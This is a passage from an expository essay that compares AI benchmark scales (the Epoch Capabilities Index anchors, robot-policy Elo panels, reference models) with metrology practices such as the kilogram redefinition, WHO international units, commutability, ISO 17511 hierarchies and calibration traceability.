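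The new definition did not make everyday calibrations more precise. Results from different experiments don't yet agree well enough for each institute to rely on its own experiment, so for now all institutes use a consensus value. BIPM's *Calculation of the Consensus Value for the Kilogram 2026* (2026) puts the old prototype 12 µg below one kilogram, with a standard uncertainty of 20 µg. Under the old definition, the prototype's mass had no uncertainty. BIPM's typical uncertainty for a customer's cylinder is 5 µg relative to the old prototype and 21 µg relative to the consensus value, which is about the 5 µg and 20 µg uncertainties combined (√(5² + 20²) ≈ 21).

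Metrology still uses artefacts. To combine the comparisons of 2019, 2021 and 2024 into one consensus value, BIPM links them through its platinum-iridium working standards, assuming these stayed stable in between. Laboratories can now test that assumption against the Planck constant.

### Two AI models at 130 and 150

AI researchers want a common scale because models often take different benchmarks, and because benchmarks stop being useful once every new model scores close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is only about a fifth of all possible pairs, but because many models had taken several benchmarks, the results overlap enough to connect them. They assumed that each score follows a simple formula:

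score = σ(α(C − D))

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The slope α determines how quickly scores on this benchmark rise with capability. If α is 1, this is the Rasch model applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions.

The scores alone cannot determine the scale. For a model with capability C = 2 on a benchmark with difficulty D = 1.5 and slope α = 2, the formula predicts a score of σ(2 × 0.5) = σ(1), or 73%. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the prediction at 73%, because the formula uses only the difference between them. Doubling all capabilities and difficulties while halving every slope also gives 73%. Someone therefore has to choose the zero point and the size of the unit, just as the Celsius scale originally needed the freezing and boiling points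 of water.

Ho and colleagues fixed their scale with a single benchmark, a 2019 set of common-sense puzzles called WinoGrande, by setting its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, has 2.65. When they used other benchmarks as the anchor, the estimates usually changed very little.

A score of 2.65 means little to most people, so the research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rescaled version of the Rosetta Stone scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index needs two models to fix its zero and unit because each model has only one parameter, its capability. A single benchmark can fix both because it has two parameters.

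Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how a computer generates thousands of sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that are plausible given the data, and rescales each set so that the two anchors get 130 and 150. Because the anchors get the same scores every time, those scores have no uncertainty, like the mass of the prototype kilogram. The uncertainty about the anchors' capability appears instead in the intervals of all the other models.

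An error in an anchor's data spreads in a similar way. Suppose that the raw capabilities are 1.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2.0 for GPT-5, so one raw unit is worth 20 index points. If someone then discovered that GPT-5 had seen some test questions during training, and that its raw capability should be 1.9, one raw unit would be worth 20/0.9, or about 22.2 points. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes for simplicity that the other models' raw values don't change.

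| Model | Raw capability | Index before the correction | Index after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0.5 | 120 | 118.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.0 | 130 | 130 |
| Middling model | 1.5 | 140 | 141.1 |
| GPT-5 | 2.0, corrected to 1.9 | 150 | 150 |
| Newer model | 2.5 | 160 | 163.3 |
| Much newer model | 4.0 | 190 | 196.7 |

GPT-5's score stays the same, although the error was in GPT-5's data. Every other model's score changes except the second anchor's, and the strongest models' scores change most. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points meant roughly that a model could complete tasks twice as long, so a shift of 3.3 or 6.7 points isn't trivial.

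People also have to know exactly which version of a model is the anchor. Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June and October 2024, and the index gives the later one 134, according to Epoch AI's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Oct 2024)*. If a laboratory mistakenly used the October version as its 130 anchor, it would stretch the 16 points between that version and the anchor at 150 into 20, and a model that should score 160 would be reported as 162.5.

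Epoch AI calls the scale arbitrary and says that it may revisit the anchors. Its *FAQ* explains that a model's score can also shift slightly when other models' results come in, because the index fits all the data together. Scores can still be compared within one edition of the index, but a company that promised new safeguards once a model scores 155 would have to say which edition it means.

### A panel of seven robot programs

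A group can also serve as the reference, in place of one or two anchors. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (Yang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach for *policies*, as roboticists call the programs that control robot arms. The study, dated 30 November 2026, covers 44 policies and 395,092 trials on four simulated benchmarks. It uses the Elo scale from chess, on which a policy rated 400 points above a task has 10-to-1 odds of succeeding, or a 91% chance.

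Developers often fine-tune a robot policy separately for each benchmark, so a policy can be much better on one than its general capability suggests. The statistical model therefore includes an *offset* for each policy on each benchmark:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = (capability + offset − difficulty) / 174

Dividing by 174 only converts Elo points into the logarithm of the odds. All benchmarks share this unit because giving each its own slope didn't improve the predictions. A panel of seven openly available policies fixes the two remaining kinds of zero point. Their average capability is set to 1500, and their average offset on each benchmark is set to zero.

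The second choice matters more because it determines how the benchmarks compare. If someone added 200 points to every offset and every difficulty on RoboDojo, the newest of the four benchmarks, the two changes would cancel in the formula and every predicted score would stay the same. But Yang and colleagues rate the median RoboDojo task about 1,200 times as difficult as the median task on LIBERO, an older benchmark, and the change would raise that ratio to about 3,700. To fix this ratio, they assume that the panel performs on every benchmark, on average, as its general capability predicts. They admit that "no data can confirm" this assumption, for the same reason that weighing the copies could never show whether the prototype had changed.

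They could test whether results on some benchmarks predict results on another, as they should if a general capability exists. For each of the 25 policies tested on at least two benchmarks, they hid all of its results on one benchmark, refitted the scale and predicted the missing scores. Over 61 such cases, the predicted average score was off by 6.8 percentage points, compared with 11.9 points for guessing the average of the other policies on the same tasks.

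The links were weaker between benchmarks with one robot arm and those with two. Predictions of results on RoboTwin 2.0, a two-armed benchmark, from LIBERO alone were less accurate than guessing the average. The largest error was for OpenVLA-OFT, a policy in the reference panel. The scale predicted that OpenVLA-OFT would score 58% on LIBERO, but it scored 97% because its developers had tuned it for that benchmark.

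A panel limits the damage from such a case. If one of seven members is off by 70 points, the panel's average moves by 10, whereas a scale anchored only to that policy would move by 70. If all seven have independent errors of similar size, the error of the average is about 38% (1/√7) of a single member's error. But averaging doesn't reduce errors the members share. If most of the seven developers had tuned their policies for LIBERO, LIBERO would look easier than it is, and comparing the panel members with each other wouldn't reveal this, much as BIPM's worn cylinders seemed correct when compared with each other.

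A panel also has gaps. Yang and colleagues only count a member on a benchmark if its average score is above 0% and below 100% on at least a quarter of the tasks, since constant failure or success reveals little about how hard the tasks are. On SimplerEnv, the fourth benchmark, only two of the seven members had any results, so they also used seven policies from outside the panel to anchor it. As policies improve and benchmarks get harder, the old members will gradually drop out and need to be replaced. But the ranking by general capability doesn't depend on which policies are on the panel, because a different panel would move every policy up or down by the same amount.

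### Keeping a reference model available

According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the lower anchor of Epoch AI's index, on 28 October 2025, and requests to them on its own platforms now fail. OpenAI will remove GPT-5 from its standard service on 11 December 2026. That gives each model about 16 months of availability.

Epoch AI can still calculate the index because the old scores still exist. But it can no longer run the anchors on a new benchmark, so it has to connect the benchmark to them through other models that have been run on both the old benchmarks and the new one. BIPM was in the same position between 1992 and 2014, when it relied on its working standards.

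Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires a model, researchers lose access to it for comparative studies. It has promised to preserve the weights and hopes to make past models available again. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity for a retired model. Outsiders can't use a preserved model as a reference until they can run it, just as laboratories couldn't measure against the prototype kilogram while it was in its vault.

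Anthropic announces a retirement at least 60 days ahead, and OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice for its main models, which is enough time to choose new anchors. Before the old anchors are retired, Epoch AI could, for instance, pick two models with public weights that now score 138 and 152 and fix those scores. Scores on the index would keep roughly their old meaning. But the two fixed scores are estimates, so any error in them would become a permanent part of the scale, even though the index would then show no uncertainty for either model.

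A hosted model can also change while it is still available. A tester sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back, but can't see which weights, hidden instructions or filters produced the answer. Using a dated name such as gpt-5-2025-08-07 helps, because a developer can later point an undated name to a newer version, but it doesn't protect against changes in the software around the model. In October 2026 Anthropic removed the *temperature* setting, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, from the newest version of its programming interface. A laboratory that had always set the temperature to zero can't do so in that version. Anthropic announced this change, but a tester might notice an unannounced one only as an unexplained shift in scores.

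Models with public weights, usually called *open-weight* models, avoid most of these problems. Anyone can store a copy, and the developer cannot withdraw it. Two laboratories can confirm that their copies are identical by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from the files, whereas no measurement can show that two platinum cylinders have exactly the same mass.

Identical weights can still produce different answers, because computers round intermediate results and the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a computer keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if it adds 0.4 and 0.4 first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Different chips and different serving software (the programs that run a model and handle requests) add in different orders. The effect is usually tiny, but when two candidates for the next word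 are almost equally likely, it can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

The effects can be much larger when a test involves more software. Yang and colleagues ran the same robot policies under different conditions or compared their own results with other people's.

| What differed | Policy and benchmark | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Policy plans anew after 5 steps or after 50 | π0 on LIBERO | 71.2% or 65.9% |
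| Older or newer version of the physics simulator | π0 on one LIBERO task | 11 or 37 of 50 |
| Simulated image left as it was or cleaned up by one of two programs | SmolVLA on one RoboTwin 2.0 task | 15, 10 or 12 of 20 |
| Who ran the test (Yang and colleagues, another research group or the policy's developer) | GR00T N1.5 on part of SimplerEnv | 54.2%, 61.9% or 67.8% |

The jump from 11 to 37 happened because the new simulator changed that task's starting scene. On tasks whose starting scene stayed the same, the success rate barely changed (69.7% and 70.0%). With only 20 trials per version, some of the variation in the third row may be due to chance.

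A usable reference needs both an AI model's weights and a written procedure that specifies the software versions, hardware and settings. The prototype kilogram also needed a procedure, because its official mass was its mass after BIPM had cleaned and washed it in a prescribed way. In 2014, this cleaning removed about 17 µg, roughly a third of the 50 µg gap between the prototype and its copies.

Another drawback of open-weight models is that their developers may optimise for benchmarks more aggressively, and Epoch AI notes some evidence of this. The models that are easiest to preserve may therefore be the ones whose benchmark scores most exaggerate their ability. An evaluator could avoid this by using unpublished questions to set reference models' values.

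### Models or datasets

As an anchor, a dataset like WinoGrande has advantages over a model. A list of questions and answers needs no special hardware, and nobody can retire it. But Ho and colleagues expect that recent reasoning models would get nearly everything on WinoGrande right, so it couldn't distinguish between two strong models. Harder benchmarks determine where those models fall on the scale, and other models' results link those benchmarks to WinoGrande. Public questions can also end up in training data, which makes them easier for new models even though the dataset hasn't changed. Keeping the questions secret prevents this but makes the reference harder to access, as the kilogram cylinder was.

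Fixed models and reference datasets also do different jobs. A fixed model is like a test weight. A laboratory runs its own test on the model, and if the score differs from the one on record, something about the test has changed. To be useful for several tests, the model has to respond to them as ordinary models do, a requirement that medical laboratories call commutability. A reference dataset, such as those China plans to develop, is more like a shared scale on which everyone can weigh their own models.

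An old model and a new set of questions, used together, can reveal errors that neither would show alone. Suppose a benchmark has been public for two years, and evaluators write a new, secret set of questions in the same style. They give both sets to an open-weight model released before the benchmark, which can't have been trained on either. It scores 60% on both, so the two sets seem about equally hard. If a new model then scores 90% on the public questions and 75% on the secret ones, it was probably trained on some of the public questions. One old model is weak evidence, since the secret questions might happen to suit it unusually well. Testing several old models from different developers would make the evidence much stronger.

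## When no SI unit exists: conventional units and biological standards

Physicists replaced the kilogram cylinder with a constant of nature, but nobody has found an equivalent for most of the biological substances that doctors want to measure. According to Bristow's *Units and traceability in biological reference materials*, a set of slides from the UK's National Institute for Biological Standards and Control (NIBSC), diagnostic laboratories can measure about 100 substances in SI units and use arbitrary units for about 500. The antibodies in a vaccinated person's blood, for instance, are a mixture of many molecules, and their total mass is a poor guide to how well they block a virus. AI evaluators have much the same problem, so these arbitrary units are probably a closer precedent for them than the kilogram.

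### A unit in a glass ampoule

When doctors began to treat diabetes with insulin in 1922, the extract was impure, so they couldn't judge its strength by weight. Researchers in Toronto proposed defining one unit as the amount of extract that lowers the blood glucose of a healthy 2 kg rabbit by 45%, as *On the occasion of the centennial of insulin therapy (1922–2022)* recounts. But rabbits differ, so the amount of insulin in one unit could vary between laboratories.

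At a conference in Edinburgh in 1923, the British physiologist Henry Dale called it "complete nonsense" to define a unit by the reactions of a limited number of animals. In Dale's account, which Bristow quotes, the sensible course was to store a stable sample, define the unit as a fixed quantity of it, and let people keep improving the methods for comparing other samples with it. When John Macleod from Toronto doubted that anyone could make a dry, stable sample of insulin, Dale took a small tube of it from a waistcoat pocket and rolled it across the table. That preparation became the first international insulin standard in 1925, and a vial of it survives at the UK medicines regulator, according to MHRA's *100 years of protecting patients through biological standards for medicines*.

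The World Health Organization (WHO) now runs this system, and NIBSC, which is part of the regulator, prepares most of its standards. For the human insulin standard of the 1980s, a Danish company donated about 200 g of crystals, enough for some 4,000 ampoules of 50 mg each. NIBSC's *Insulin, Human* (2010) describes how 23 laboratories in 16 countries compared the crystals with the existing standard by injecting both into mice and rabbits. Their combined estimate of the crystals' activity was 26.0 International Units (IU) per milligram, with a 95% range of 25.5 to 26.4. A WHO committee then fixed the value at 26.0, so one IU of human insulin became, by definition, the activity in 0.03846 mg of those crystals.

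If a substance has never had a standard, there is nothing to compare it with, so the committee picks a number. NIBSC calls this first value arbitrary and points out that the IU does not exist apart from its standard. Laboratories use ampoules of the standard to calibrate their own working standards, and test everyday samples against those. Before stocks run out, WHO organises another study to compare a replacement with the old standard.

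A replacement standard gets an exact value, even if the comparison with the old one was rough. Bristow's example is thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH), which doctors measure to check the thyroid gland. A comparison with the old standard put the new one at 37 thousandths of an IU per ampoule, give or take 21%. WHO assigned it a value of 37 thousandths, with no uncertainty. Bristow defends this by arguing that the old unit ceases to exist and the new ampoule defines its replacement. This is logically sound, and the old kilogram worked the same way, but it doesn't help a doctor who follows a patient across the changeover. If the comparison was wrong by the full 21%, a level of 4.0 in old units could be reported as anywhere from about 3.3 to 5.1 in new ones.

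Insulin no longer depends on this system, because chemists can now make it pure and identify it completely. The current standard's value is given as a mass, 9.19 mg per ampoule with an uncertainty of 0.05 mg. NIBSC's *2nd International Standard for insulin, human* (2019) also gives a conversion factor of 0.0347 mg of pure insulin per IU, which makes 264.8 IU per ampoule. Laboratories that used antibodies that bind to insulin to compare the new ampoules with an older standard got an average of 267.1 IU, less than 1% higher. It would be hard to do the same for TSH, because the sugar chains on its molecules vary.

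### Relative potency and parallel curves

To measure a sample in IU, a laboratory finds the amount that has the same effect as a known amount of the standard. Suppose that 0.5 IU of the standard lowers a rabbit's blood glucose by 20% and 1 IU lowers it by 30%. If 10 microlitres of an unknown sample lower it by 20% and 20 microlitres by 30%, the sample behaves exactly like a dilution of the standard. Both doses give the same *relative potency*, 0.5 IU in 10 microlitres, or 50 IU per millilitre.

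Now suppose it takes 40 microlitres of the sample to lower blood glucose by 30%. The sample then seems to contain 50 IU per millilitre at the low dose and 25 at the high dose, so no single potency describes it. Laboratories check for this by plotting the response against the logarithm of the dose. If the sample acts like a dilution of the standard, its curve has the same shape as the standard's and lies a constant distance to the left or right of it. This property is called *parallelism*, and a relative potency means very little without it.

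Even when the curves are parallel, the measured potency can depend on when blood is drawn. Pingel, Volund and colleagues (1985), in *Biological potency of porcine, bovine and human insulins in the rabbit*, analysed 508 tests on about 14,000 rabbits. The standard at the time was a mixture of 52% beef and 48% pork insulin. The curves were parallel, but in blood drawn two and a half hours after the injection, human insulin appeared 18% weaker than in blood drawn after 30 minutes, pork insulin 12% weaker, and beef insulin 9% stronger. This was probably because human and pork insulin act faster in rabbits than beef insulin and wear off sooner. When Pingel and colleagues tested pork insulin against pork insulin, the timing made no significant difference. They concluded that each species needed its own standard, and WHO introduced three in the 1980s.

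### When the reference behaves unlike the samples

Hospitals usually use several competing chemical tests rather than rabbits. A reference material can bring these tests into agreement only if it reacts to them as patients' blood does, a property called *commutability*. Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025), in *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration*, explain that the same amount of the substance must produce the same response in the reference material as in routine samples, on different measuring systems. A material is commutable for a particular pair of procedures, so one that works for two tests may fail for a third.

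Without commutability, calibration can make results worse. In an invented example, two tests agree on patients' blood, but test B responds weakly to the purified reference material. Test B reads 80 for the material instead of the certified 100, so a technician multiplies all of test B's results by 1.25, and the two tests no longer agree on patients' blood.

| What the laboratory measures | Test A | Test B before recalibration | Test B after recalibration |
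|---|---|---|---|
| Reference material with an assigned value of 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| A patient's blood | 80 | 80 | 100 |

The two tests now give the same result for the reference material, but their results for the patient's sample differ by 25%. The technician followed the rules, and the paperwork shows an unbroken chain of calibrations.

Such failures may be common. NIBSC was able to check the 2019 insulin standard in 14 laboratories and found it commutable in 8. The material it replaced was commutable in 7. NIBSC cautions that the criterion was statistical and didn't consider whether the differences would matter to patients. A commutable material can make tests agree much more closely. *Assessment of WHO 07/202 reference material and human serum pools for commutability* describes tests for a protein related to iron deficiency. Their results on the same blood samples varied by 1.6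 to 8.1 mg per litre before the manufacturers calibrated them with a WHO material, and by 0.5 to 2.0 mg per litre afterwards.

### Six levels of reference

ISO 17511, *In vitro diagnostic medical devices* (2020), sets out how manufacturers of medical tests must establish traceability. It describes six calibration hierarchies, which differ in the best reference available. In the table, the SI links and the descriptions of the middle levels follow Theodorsson's *The six Traceability Models of ISO 17511:2020* (2022).

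| Highest reference available | Typical case |
|---|---|
| Reference procedure and pure reference material, with traceability to the SI | Glucose, cholesterol |
| Agreed reference procedure that defines the measurand, with traceability to the SI | Activity of an enzyme |
| Reference procedure calibrated with one particular material, with traceability to the SI | Protein detected through one of its fragments |
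| Conventional reference material, such as a WHO standard | TSH |
| International protocol for bringing different methods into agreement | Substance with no suitable reference material or procedure |
| Manufacturer's own material | Test with no outside reference |

The 2020 edition added the fifth level, according to JCTLM (2021), a joint committee on traceability in laboratory medicine. This level lets manufacturers make their tests agree even when nobody can show that the common value is correct. Laboratories call this *harmonisation*, as opposed to *standardisation*, which requires a higher reference.

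An AI test could reach the top level if it measured running time or energy use, which have SI units. A reference model whose value many laboratories had agreed on would be at the fourth level. Most AI benchmarks today are at the sixth, because whoever builds the test also chooses the reference, if there is one. The two anchor models of the Epoch Capabilities Index are also at the sixth level, because one research group selected them for its own scale.

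Bristow objected to an earlier draft of ISO 17511 because it seemed to place SI units above International Units. Many biological molecules exist in active and inactive forms, and often only the active form matters to the patient. A precise measurement of their combined mass is then less useful than a rough measure of activity. Bristow worked for the institute that makes the International Units, but the argument is good and also applies to AI. Evaluators can count a model's parameters exactly and measure its training computation quite well, but a buyer can't use either number to predict how many bugs the model will fix.

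Li and Plebani (2026), in *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine*, compare ISO 17511 with how people develop machine-learning systems for medical laboratories. They warn against treating a carefully curated dataset as a certified reference material, because such a dataset doesn't pass on assigned values through a series of calibrations. An expert's label is not automatically a high-level reference either. The warning is just as relevant to benchmarks, although the paper is about AI as a laboratory tool rather than the testing of AI.

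### Two scales for the same blood test

Doctors monitor diabetes by measuring glycated haemoglobin (HbA1c), which is haemoglobin with glucose attached. Because red blood cells live for about four months, HbA1c reflects a patient's average blood glucose over recent months. The measurement has two official scales.

American chemists began work on one of the HbA1c scales in 1993. They wanted different laboratories' results to match those of a large trial that had linked HbA1c to the complications of diabetes, and their national programme, the NGSP, completed the standardisation in 1996, according to *Clinical application guidelines for blood glucose monitoring in China* (2022). The older method behind this scale couldn't fully separate HbA1c from similar substances. The international federation of clinical chemists, the IFCC, instead defined HbA1c by the exact place where glucose attaches on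 the haemoglobin molecule, and developed a reference procedure for it. An enzyme cuts a short fragment off the haemoglobin, and the laboratory compares the amounts of the fragment with and without glucose, as *Impact of haemoglobin variants on the use of haemoglobin A1c* describes.

An equation in *Estimation of the hemoglobin glycation rate constant* connects the two scales:

NGSP (%) = 0.0915 × IFCC (mmol/mol) + 2.153

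An IFCC value of 48 mmol/mol means that 4.8% of the haemoglobin carries glucose at the specified place. The equation converts this to 6.5% on the American scale, the usual threshold for diagnosing diabetes. A sample with no HbA1c would convert to about 2.2%, which fits with the older method having counted other substances too. If the true amount doubles from 48 to 96 mmol/mol, the American value rises only from 6.5% to 10.9%. People can therefore compare differences on either scale, but a ratio calculated on one scale doesn't hold on the other.

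Laboratories still report the less specific American values because doctors' treatment targets and decades of research use them. The equation lets laboratories keep those values while the IFCC procedure serves as the reference. This works only because both methods respond mainly to the same molecule and laboratories ran both on the same blood samples to find the equation. If two AI benchmarks rank the same models differently, no equation of this kind can convert scores on one into scores on the other.

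### Hardness and other quantities defined by a procedure

Engineers face a different problem with the hardness of metals. People have a rough idea of hardness, but resistance to scratching, bending and denting are not the same thing, and no single physical quantity covers them all. The Rockwell tests get around this by prescribing a procedure. For the C scale, a machine presses a diamond cone into the metal with a small force of 98 newtons, increases the force to 1,471 newtons, and then returns to the small force. The operator reads how much deeper the cone now sits than at the start, and calculates:

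hardness = 100 − depth in millimetres ÷ 0.002

If the diamond cone has gone 0.08 mm deeper, the Rockwell hardness is 60, which is typical of a good knife. If the operator holds the large force for too long and the metal gives way by another 0.004 mm, the result drops to 58. The procedure therefore has to specify times as well as forces and the shape of the diamond, all of which laboratories can trace to the SI. Institutes also sell steel blocks of known hardness for checking machines. But a value of 60 doesn't mean the metal is twice as hard as one with a value of 30, and softer metals need another scale that uses a ball instead of a cone. Conversion tables between the scales are approximate and depend on the metal.

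Enzymes are at the second level of ISO 17511 for a similar reason. Laboratories measure how fast an enzyme drives a reaction, and the speed depends on temperature and the other chemicals present. Theodorsson explains that the reference procedure is therefore part of the definition of what laboratories measure, and that procedure must describe the equipment, reagents, reaction conditions and calculation in enough detail for any qualified laboratory to repeat it.

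This is the easiest practice for AI evaluators to adopt. They could define a quantity such as "share of these 500 bugs fixed in one attempt, with this software, within 30 minutes, according to this grader". This would leave little definitional uncertainty, but someone would still have to find out what the result predicts about a buyer's own bugs. Engineers have spent a century learning which Rockwell values a drill or a gear needs, and AI evaluators would have to gain similar experience while the models keep changing.

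### Two AI models on three tests

Evaluators who want a number that holds for more than one test could try relative potency, which would mean running a fixed reference model alongside each new candidate and reporting how the two compare. In the following invented results, the odds are the number of successes per failure, so a score of 75% means odds of 3.

| Test | Reference model | Candidate | Ratio of the odds |
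|---|---|---|---|
| Recent Python bugs | 60% (odds 1.5) | 75% (odds 3) | 2.0 |
| Harder Python bugs | 30% (odds 0.43) | 46.2% (odds 0.86) | 2.0 |
| Bugs in C programs | 60% (odds 1.5) | 62% (odds 1.63) | 1.1 |

The scores and the gap between them differ across the first two tests, but the candidate has twice the reference's odds on both. The Rasch model predicts a constant ratio, because subtracting the reference's log odds from the candidate's cancels the test's difficulty and leaves only the difference in ability, here 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). Test difficulty corresponds to the dose, and the constant ratio corresponds to parallel curves. If evaluators had assigned the reference model 100 bug-fixing units, the candidate would have 200.

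The C bugs don't fit. Chance is an unlikely explanation if each test has 500 questions, since the 95% ranges would be roughly 1.5 to 2.6 for the first ratio and 0.8 to 1.4 for the third. The candidate may be better at Python than at C, in which case 200 units is a reasonable value for Python but misleading for C.

But the mix of questions can produce the same scores. Suppose that the C test consists of 60% easy bugs, which the reference model fixes 98% of the time, and 40% very hard ones, which it fixes 3% of the time. Its average is 60%. A candidate with exactly twice the odds on every bug would fix 99% of the easy ones and 5.8% of the hard ones, for an average of 61.7%. The relative value would be correct, but the average would barely show it. Evaluators can distinguish between these cases by comparing the models on groups of questions of similar difficulty, instead of calculating one ratio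 from the overall scores. They need many questions, because even with 200 hard bugs, the difference between fixing 3% and 5.8% is only about six bugs.

The method also works poorly when a new model is much stronger than the reference. When a hormone sample is too strong, a laboratory dilutes it until its effect is close to that of the standard, but evaluators can't dilute an AI model. If a new model has 100 times the reference's odds, it scores 99.3% on a test where the reference scores 60%. On a harder test where the new model scores 60%, the reference scores about 1.5%, or seven or eight questions out of 500, so a few faulty questions could change the odds ratio a lot. Evaluators would need intermediate reference models and would have to replace them far more often than WHO replaces its insulin standard.

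A reference model also needs to be commutable. Suppose an older reference model writes its answers in an unusual format, and one laboratory's grader rejects a tenth of its correct answers as a result. The model scores 54% there and 60% at a second laboratory. If the first laboratory corrects for this by multiplying all its scores by 60/54, it raises the score of a new model with an ordinary format from 75%, which was correct, to 83%. To prevent this, evaluators could run ten or so ordinary models through both laboratories' procedures and plot one set of scores against the other. The reference model is suitable for that pair of procedures only if it falls on the same line as the others.

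### Whether AI needs a conventional unit

The argument for a unit is mostly practical. Dale's insulin ampoule let laboratories compare doses decades before anyone knew the molecule's structure, and AI evaluators likewise need a unit before they have a theory of reasoning. Tying the unit to a stored model would also let them improve their tests without changing the scale.

Biologists have a good answer to the objection that no single number can describe a model's many abilities, which is to use several. One reference material can carry several units, according to *Vaccine International Standards (IS)*, IABS's slides on a draft of WHO's new recommendations. The rabies vaccine standard has one unit for how well the vaccine protects mice and another for the amount of a certain protein. In *Analysis of Serological Biomarkers of SARS-CoV-2 Infection in Convalescent Samples*, a study of COVID-19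 patients, a single reference serum received three values: 504 and 98 units per millilitre for antibodies against two parts of the virus, and 76 for its ability to stop infection. Even units with the same name may not be comparable. An IU of antibodies against one type of human papillomavirus has no fixed relation to an IU for another type, according to *WHO International Standards for antibodies to HPV6 HPV11 HPV31 HPV33 HPV45 HPV52*.

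A reference model could likewise have one value for fixing Python bugs and another for answering chemistry questions. This works for abilities that evaluators can define and test separately. It doesn't provide a single figure for general capability, and judging by vaccine standards, such a figure is probably not worth pursuing.

The objection that AI models differ in kind is harder to answer. Human and pork insulin differ in just one of their 51 amino acids, yet WHO gave them separate standards. Two AI models from different developers may differ in training data, tools and ways of reasoning. Using a panel of models as the reference, as Yang and colleagues did for robots, doesn't solve this, because a panel resembles the old mixture of beef and pork insulin, which matched neither animal's insulin. WHO has responded to such differences by making more standards, and the MHRA now supplies over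 450 of them. AI evaluators could likewise keep separate references for, say, models that answer immediately and models that reason at length first. But developers could invent a new kind of model within a year, whereas hormones stay the same for centuries. It may be more honest to check each new model on several tests and report no relative value if the ratios disagree. NIBSC's studies can end that way too, since one of their purposes is to find out whether a single material and unit suit all the available methods.

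A poor choice of unit can also become permanent. Doctors measure anti-Müllerian hormone in fertility treatment using a unit called the nanogram, whose origins *Establishment of a WHO Reference Reagent for anti-Mullerian hormone* describes as unclear. Manufacturers passed it from one test to the next by comparing blood samples. Doctors now use the result to calculate the dose of a fertility drug, so correcting the nanogram would give patients the wrong dose until someone also changed the formula. A unit for AI evaluation could become similarly hard to change once laws or safety policies use it to set thresholds.

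HbA1c and insulin show that an old convention can be replaced, though insulin took 94 years to go from Dale's ampoule to a standard with a value in mass units. AI evaluators have one advantage, because they can store a model's answers and regrade them on a new scale, whereas a blood sample eventually runs out. They could also label the unit properly from the start. IUPAC, the international union of chemists, recommends that laboratories call quantities without a recognised dimension "arbitrary" and name the procedure and the calibrator. A score would then read something like "200 arbitrary Python bug-fixing units, by procedure 3, relative to reference model R". This label is clumsy, but a buyer could see from it which other scores are comparable.

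## Linking a result to its reference: calibration chains for AI tests

A buyer can see from a label such as "200 arbitrary Python bug-fixing units, relative to reference model R" which reference the evaluators chose. But the score has a known relation to that reference only if somebody has compared the two, directly or in steps. Inspectors and laboratories linked the cheese on the shop scale to the kilogram through a series of weighings. AI evaluators most need a series of comparisons like this when marking an answer takes judgement. They often leave the marking to another AI model, and they can't know how reliable its verdicts are until they have compared some of them with more reliable ones.

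### What a traceability claim must contain

In NIST's policy, Possolo and colleagues divide the VIM's definition of traceability into six requirements for every link in the chain. The table applies these requirements to the shop scale and to an automated grader, using invented details.

| Requirement | Shop scale | Automated grader |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined property | Mass of the cheese without its wrapper | Share of a model's answers that are correct under written rules |
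| A full description of the measuring system | Type of scale, settings, location | Exact version of the grader, its prompt and settings |
| A result with its uncertainty | 1,000 g ± 0.8 g | 66.7% ± 4.6 points |
| A full specification of the reference at the time of the comparison | A particular 1 kg weight and its current certificate | An expert panel's verdicts on 300 answers, given in March under version 2 of the rules |
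| Evidence that the measuring system was in good order | Regular checks with a second weight | Regular regrading of a fixed set of answers |
| Evidence that the reference was in good order | The weight's calibration history | The panel's verdicts when it unknowingly marks some answers twice |

According to JCGM's entry *metrological traceability*, the reference can be a unit, a measurement standard or a measurement procedure. The chain may branch because a result often depends on several measured inputs, and the effort spent on each input should match its influence on the result. For example, the computer's clock is one of the inputs to a bug-fixing test with a 30-minute time limit. An error of a second would hardly change the score, so the clock doesn't need laboratory calibration.

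Only results can be traceable, so a company can't sell a "traceable grader". Using the same grader as a government institute doesn't make a laboratory's score traceable either. Possolo and colleagues accept the phrase "traceable to NIST" only as shorthand for traceability to a standard that NIST maintains. A laboratory also can't base a traceability claim on a NIST certified material that has expired.

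A traceable result can still be too uncertain for the decision at hand, and JCGM adds that traceability doesn't rule out mistakes.

### Provenance

Software engineers and regulators often use "traceability" to mean a record of where data or a program came from and who changed it. White, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Provenance information in metrological traceability*, call this record *provenance* and distinguish it from metrological traceability. They work at five national metrology institutes and want to attach provenance records to calibration certificates.

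In one example, an institute measures the same object with its primary standard and an independent control standard, then repeats both measurements much later. If the two standards still agree, the primary standard has probably not drifted. The provenance record connects each point on the institute's control chart to the measurement and equipment that produced it. The record is evidence for a traceability claim, but the values come from the measurements.

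If an AI laboratory logged the model's weights, every prompt and answer, and the version of the grader, anyone could use the log to repeat the test and get the same 70% pass rate. But they would also need a calibration of the grader to learn how often a "pass" means that the answer is correct. The calibration in turn depends on the log, because without it nobody could show that the calibrated grader is the one that marked the test.

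### Verdicts that are class labels

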